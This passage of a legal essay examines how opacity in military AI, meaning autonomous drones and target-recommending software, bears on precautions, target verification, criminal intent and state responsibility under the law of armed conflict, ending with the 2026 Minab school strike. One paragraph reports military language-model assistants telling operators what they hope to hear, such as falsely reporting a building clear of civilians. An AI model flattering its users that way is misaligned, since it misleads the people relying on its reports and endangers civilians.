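The comparison changes if the enemy paints the roofs of the flats white. Nobody has tested drone A against painted roofs, so its excellent record doesn't show how it would perform. Drone B's engineers know that it relies on pale roofs and can warn the commander before anyone tries this. Explanations are therefore most useful against an inventive enemy, and Kwik and van Engers were right to insist that commanders consider countermeasures. However, the commander needs only a warning from the engineers,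 who are the ones that need the explanation.

### The intended operational environment

Kwik's later work is largely about how to get such warnings to commanders. He summarises his book on the subject in *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point. Kwik writes that an experienced commander can see why a rocket launcher is dangerous near civilians, but that no amount of experience would let him foresee that a reflection from a stained-glass window could make his drone fail.

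He proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "intended operational environment", meaning the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the weapon. His example is towns and suburbs of medium to low density, in daytime, without extreme weather, against regular forces. A commander who stays within those limits can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment.

Kwik also divides the work between the state and the commander. By the time of an attack, the commander can't make the weapon more reliable or easier to understand. The state has to give him the limits, accuracy figures and training, and he has to judge whether the attack fits them. To help him do this, the book turns the rules of Articles 51 and 57 into a flowchart, where some paths end in an instruction not to use the weapon. Kwik says that commanders under pressure can't study explainable-AI tools or compare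 half a dozen measures of accuracy. His 2024 position on what users need is close to Wood's, though Kwik puts more trust in written limits.

The idea improves on the 2021 article, which recommended restrictions on use but did not say how to draw them up. But Kwik oversells it when he says it "offers guarantees" to commanders. The limits in his example allow use in towns with stained-glass windows, so the drone could fail there even if everyone kept to them. Conditions can also change mid-flight, if night falls or irregular fighters arrive, and the commander then needs a way to recall the drone. The limits make it more reasonable for the commander to rely on the drone, but they can't make it safe against a fault that nobody has found.

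The Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* describes a 2025 chapter in which Kwik addresses faults of that kind. He accepts that some risks become apparent only after deployment, and that even careful operators may cause civilian harm they could not have foreseen. But he doesn't want armies to dismiss such harm as an accident of war. Once an army knows that a reflection caused a bad strike, it can foresee another, and it should change the limits before it uses the drone again.

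Kwik is also building a toolkit to help developers, the officials who buy and evaluate systems, commanders and operators ask the right questions. He described it in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation in Brussels on 25 June (Kwik, 2026). The toolkit lists factors that affect legal compliance, such as the environment, how the system identifies targets and how people interact with it. It covers how to evaluate each factor and how the factors relate to each other, including which combinations are dangerous. One factor is the delay before users notice what a strike has done. A long delay would be especially dangerous with a weapon that attacks many targets quickly, because the weapon could repeat a mistake several times before anyone stopped it.

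Kwik planned to make the toolkit freely available in the last quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether he had done so by early December.

### Software that only recommends targets

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision but leaves it to a person. The 2021 article excludes such systems, and its central argument does not apply to them unchanged. A commander using an autonomous drone has to foresee what the machine will do, whereas a commander given a recommendation has to judge whether a claim is true, for instance that a warehouse holds ammunition. If he then attacks the warehouse with an ordinary guided bomb, he can foresee how the bomb will behave.

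The duty to verify targets is a better basis for the extension. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the software to recommend it, or how the software weighed that information. Sullivan thinks the same ignorance undermines the duty of constant care to spare civilians, which requires commanders to stay aware of a changing situation. He sees particular difficulty with civilians who lose their protection by taking part in the fighting, because a commander must judge honestly from all the relevant facts.

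An officer can verify a target without knowing why the software selected it, for example by sending a reconnaissance drone to watch soldiers carry shells into the warehouse. Sullivan therefore overstates the point if he means that verification always requires an explanation. The software's output is much like a tip from an anonymous informant, which armies do not have to ignore.

But the officer needs to know where the recommendation came from to tell whether his other evidence is independent of it. If he confirms it with an intercepted phone call that the software also relied on, he has only one piece of evidence but thinks he has two. A list of the sources behind each recommendation would solve this problem, even if the network that combined them remained opaque.

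Article 57 requires planners to verify the objectives they are about to attack, so they need evidence about each one. A good overall accuracy rate is not enough. If the software is right 90% of the time, about ten of every hundred recommended targets are wrong, and the rate does not show which ones. Verification becomes harder when the software recommends targets quickly. Sullivan cites Israeli officials who said that a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") had raised the number of targets they could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Five analysts working eight hours each could spend 24 minutes on each of 100 targets. Adding analysts or reducing the number of recommendations would help as much as better explanations.

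Some systems attach a confidence score to each output. In *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, Klonowska (2026) warns that these scores do not translate directly into legal doubt. Militaries struggle to interpret them, and some are experimenting with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often. Such a threshold could reduce officers' doubt without making the identification of any target more certain. Klonowska proposes a standard of "reasonable reliance", under which commanders should actively question whether relying on the system is reasonable in the situation at hand. This is close to the 2021 article's standard for commanders who use a weapon, though she reaches it through a separate argument about decision-support systems.

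Language models add a further problem because their answers can depend on what the user seems to want. In an interview with van Turennout in *AI in the battlefield*, Kwik describes military assistants that put pleasing their operators before reporting facts. For example, an assistant might tell an officer who hopes a target is clear of civilians that none remain, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik recommends technical fixes, changes to operating procedures and training to make operators aware of the problem.

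Asking such an assistant to explain its answer may not help, since the explanation can be as agreeable as the answer. Wood's worry about misleading explanations is more serious here, because the officer's own hopes would shape the explanation. He would do better to ask a neutral question, such as how many people entered the building today, and then look at the surveillance footage himself.

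## Investigation and blame after an unlawful attack

Suppose the drone hits the flats instead of the warehouse and kills twenty people. The army must then find out what happened, prevent a repeat, and prosecute anyone who committed a crime. Kwik and van Engers argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that all of this is difficult, perhaps impossible, if nobody can tell why the drone targeted the flats.

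Kwik and van Engers rely on two duties from the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, suppression and repression. Suppression applies to every violation and means ending it and preventing its repetition, for example by investigating, disciplining soldiers or rewriting operating instructions. Repression means criminal prosecution, which the treaties require for "grave breaches", a list of especially serious violations that includes wilfully attacking civilians.

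Both duties apply only if there was a violation, and a strike that goes wrong is not always a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and reasonably expected the drone to hit the warehouse, he broke no rule. Kwik and van Engers don't make this distinction when they write that the user must find and correct the cause of a malfunction. The omission matters little in practice, because an army can't tell whether a strike was unlawful until it has investigated.

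### Finding the fault

Kwik and van Engers do not set out a procedure, but an investigation of the drone might go like this:

1. Recover what the drone recorded, including its camera images and the label it gave the building.
2. Run the same version of the software on those images and see whether it repeats the mistake.
3. Change one thing at a time, for instance by editing the snow out of the images, until the software labels the building correctly.
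4. Test the suspected cause on other snow-covered buildings.
5. Correct the software, forbid flights in snow or withdraw the drone.

Engineers can do all of this without understanding the network's inner workings, since they are only finding out how its inputs affect its outputs. They might well also fix the drone by retraining it on snowy pictures, so Kwik and van Engers's quotation from Thomas Keeley, the head of a software company, that "you cannot fix what you cannot understand" is too strong. But without understanding the network, the engineers would have to test it again to learn what else the retraining had changed.

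The procedure fails at the first step if the images were destroyed with the drone. A drone could transmit them before impact, but armies want autonomous drones partly because the enemy jams radio links, so the images are most likely to be missing where armies most need these weapons. If the drone learns in the field or behaves partly at random, the engineers also need the exact version that flew and the random numbers it used. Without those records, even a highly explainable model would not help them. A second drone that films the strike might help investigators more than an explainable model would.

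Diagnosing a fault is more urgent when weapons share software. If one soldier mistakes flats for a warehouse, others won't necessarily do the same, but 200 drones running the same software all have the same fault. If 50 of them each attack one target in snow, and the fault sends one in five to the wrong building, the army will hit about ten wrong buildings. Kwik and van Engers therefore want any correction to reach every affected system. If an enemy trick caused the failure, other commanders can allow for that trick when they plan attacks.

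An army that can't find the cause can still ground all 200 drones, and Kwik and van Engers accept withdrawal as an alternative to repair. Opacity therefore seldom makes suppression impossible, but the army may have to ground its whole fleet in the middle of a war when a ban on flying in snow would have been enough.

### Proving intent

Kwik and van Engers dismiss the idea of holding a drone itself accountable, since the Geneva Conventions refer to "persons". They also report wide opposition to strict liability for military use, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove any fault. A prosecution would therefore have to focus on the people who designed or used the drone, and on what they knew or wanted.

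Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that the defendant meant to cause the result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who believes that the drone has a one-in-five chance of hitting the flats, and hopes it won't, does not meet that standard. He would not meet it even if the engineers had fully explained the network to him, so the obstacle to his conviction is Article 30 rather than the network's opacity.

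A lower standard, dolus eventualis, covers someone who knows of a risk and reconciles himself to it. Kwik and van Engers cite a 2007 ICC decision for the definition, but ICC judges rejected dolus eventualis under Article 30 in 2009 and 2012. It remains important in many national legal systems. Kwik and van Engers say even this standard will not be met if the user "operates in complete obscurity".

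Their main illustration comes from finance. Michael Coscia, a trader, used a program that placed large orders he meant to cancel, in order to move the price and profit from smaller, genuine orders. This is called spoofing, and it is a crime in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *US v. Coscia* in 2017, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked his programmer for a program that did this. That request made it possible to prove his intent even though a program placed the orders.

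Yavar Bathaee doubts that a court could have convicted Coscia without that evidence. In his variant, the trader tells the program only to maximise profit, and the program learns by itself that spoofing works. The market suffers the same harm, but nobody asked for the spoofing and perhaps nobody knew about it. A military equivalent would be a drone that engineers train to destroy as much ammunition as possible. If the training carries no penalty for hitting homes, the drone might learn to attack any building with a lorry outside.

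Bathaee's variant makes intent hard to prove, but it still leaves evidence. The training records would show that somebody chose the goal and left civilians out of it. They would not prove that he wanted civilians to die, but they might prove that he ignored an obvious danger. Intent also becomes easier to prove after the first such strike, because anyone who learns what the drone did and sends it out again unchanged can no longer claim to be surprised.

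### Proving causation

Kwik and van Engers contrast two accidents. In one, a gust of wind pushes a missile off course, and it hits an apartment instead of the military radio station next door. The wind is the direct cause, but the person who launched the missile still legally caused the harm, because most legal systems ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. In the other, an opaque system misclassifies a target and nobody knows why. A court then can't easily decide whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the cause. They cite the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who speculates that courts might hesitate to blame the user.

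The enemy's actions can also make it harder to assign blame. Suppose an enemy soldier disguises himself so that the drone won't recognise him, and the disguise somehow leads it to misclassify a civilian as a target. A court might treat his act as a new cause that relieves the commander of blame. But the soldier was even less able than the commander to foresee the error, so shifting the blame to him raises the same problem.

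Whether a weapon's opacity prevents a finding that the commander caused an accident depends on how precisely he must have foreseen it. The person who launched the missile foresaw that wind can push missiles off course, but not that particular gust. Likewise, a commander may know that drones sometimes hit the wrong building without knowing that snow confuses his. Civil courts often accept such general foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the British Post Office liable for a boy's burns after a paraffin lamp exploded in a manhole, because a burn from the lamp was foreseeable even though the explosion was not. Criminal courts may require more specific foresight, but they need not require an explanation of how the neural network works.

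### Ignorance as a shield

Kwik and van Engers conclude that high opacity could shield users and designers from blame by keeping them ignorant. This worry is reasonable because an army that can escape blame through ignorance has little reason to learn more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) also urges states to acknowledge that military AI creates new problems of accountability for violations.

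But a person can be reckless without understanding a weapon. Roughly, he is reckless if he knows of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason. Suppose the engineers warn a commander that nobody has tested the drone in snow, and he sends it over a snowy town anyway, although he could have waited a day. He doesn't know how it might fail, but he knows that it might and that people live there. He is reckless because he knew of a gap in the evidence and ignored it. Another commander uses the same drone on a clear day, after reviewers have told him that it errs once in a thousand flights. He isn't reckless, even though he understands the network no better than the first commander.

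This also weakens the claim about "complete obscurity". A commander who knows he has no idea what his drone will do over a town is aware of a serious risk. Opacity protects him much better if nobody warned him and he had no reason to ask. Written limits on use, such as those in Kwik's 2024 book, would remove some of that protection, because a commander who exceeded them would have taken a risk he had been told about in writing.

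Only some courts accept recklessness as enough for a war crimes conviction. The best-known precedent is the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The Yugoslav tribunal's trial judges convicted him in 2003 over a campaign of sniping and shelling. They held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently, and the appeals judges agreed in 2006. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox 2021) critically examines the wider claim that such judgments make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general. The ICC's stricter standard is a good reason to be cautious about that claim.

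*Galić* is also an imperfect precedent for the drone. Galić's forces attacked civilians for months, whereas the commander aimed at a warehouse. The judges did accept that an indiscriminate attack may amount to an attack on civilians, so a prosecutor could argue that sending an untested drone over a town amounted to one. But Additional Protocol I lists indiscriminate attacks as a separate grave breach, which requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. A reckless commander might therefore be guilty of attacking civilians under the reasoning in *Galić* but not of that grave breach.

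### When no individual is guilty

Kwik and van Engers give state responsibility one sentence, noting that a breach of IHL could give rise to it. State responsibility deserves more attention because it avoids much of the problem of intent. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles set no general requirement to prove that anyone intended the breach. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations.

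Suppose the engineers knew about the problem with snow but not about the attack, and never told the commander, who had no reason to suspect a fault. Perhaps neither the engineers nor the commander are criminals, but a warning was feasible and the state failed to give one, so it has probably breached the duty to take precautions.

State responsibility still depends on a breach. If nobody working for the state could reasonably have discovered the problem with snow, no warning was feasible. The state may then have committed no breach, and the families in the flats may have no claim. Opacity makes that outcome more likely, though a state that tested too little can't plead that the fault was hard to find. A state also can't satisfy the duty of repression by paying compensation, because that duty requires it to prosecute people.

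### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, killing at least 156 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The missiles hit where they were aimed, so the mistake was in the choice of target. The US military plans strikes with a decision-support system called Maven, a kind of tool that the 2021 article excludes.

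Press accounts describe several failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Earlier, in March, Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target.

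Investigators can establish most of this from databases, photographs, staffing records and messages. None of these accounts attributes the strike to a model that nobody could explain. Over-reliance on AI might involve opacity if analysts accepted a recommendation because they couldn't check it, but they might have been able to check it and not had time. To find out, investigators would need a log of what the software displayed and what each analyst did next. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

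The UN mission reached its legal conclusion without any account of the software. In September it found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without sufficiently verifying it. The mission considered this more than negligence because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

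Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that a criminal court would need a particular person who knew of the risk, and a finding that "the US" knew doesn't identify one.

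It is easier to argue that the United States broke the rule on precautions. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concluded in March that the United States "almost certainly" did so, under customary law that it accepts. American military law may be a more realistic way to prosecute individuals than the Rome Statute. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes an analysis by Orenstein, who points to Article 92 of the US military code. A prosecutor using that article would have to prove that someone culpably neglected a legal duty, but not that he intended to hit a school.

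The Pentagon has evidence that could settle much of this. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect publication before 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Secrecy has so far been the main obstacle for outsiders, and more explainable software would not remove it.
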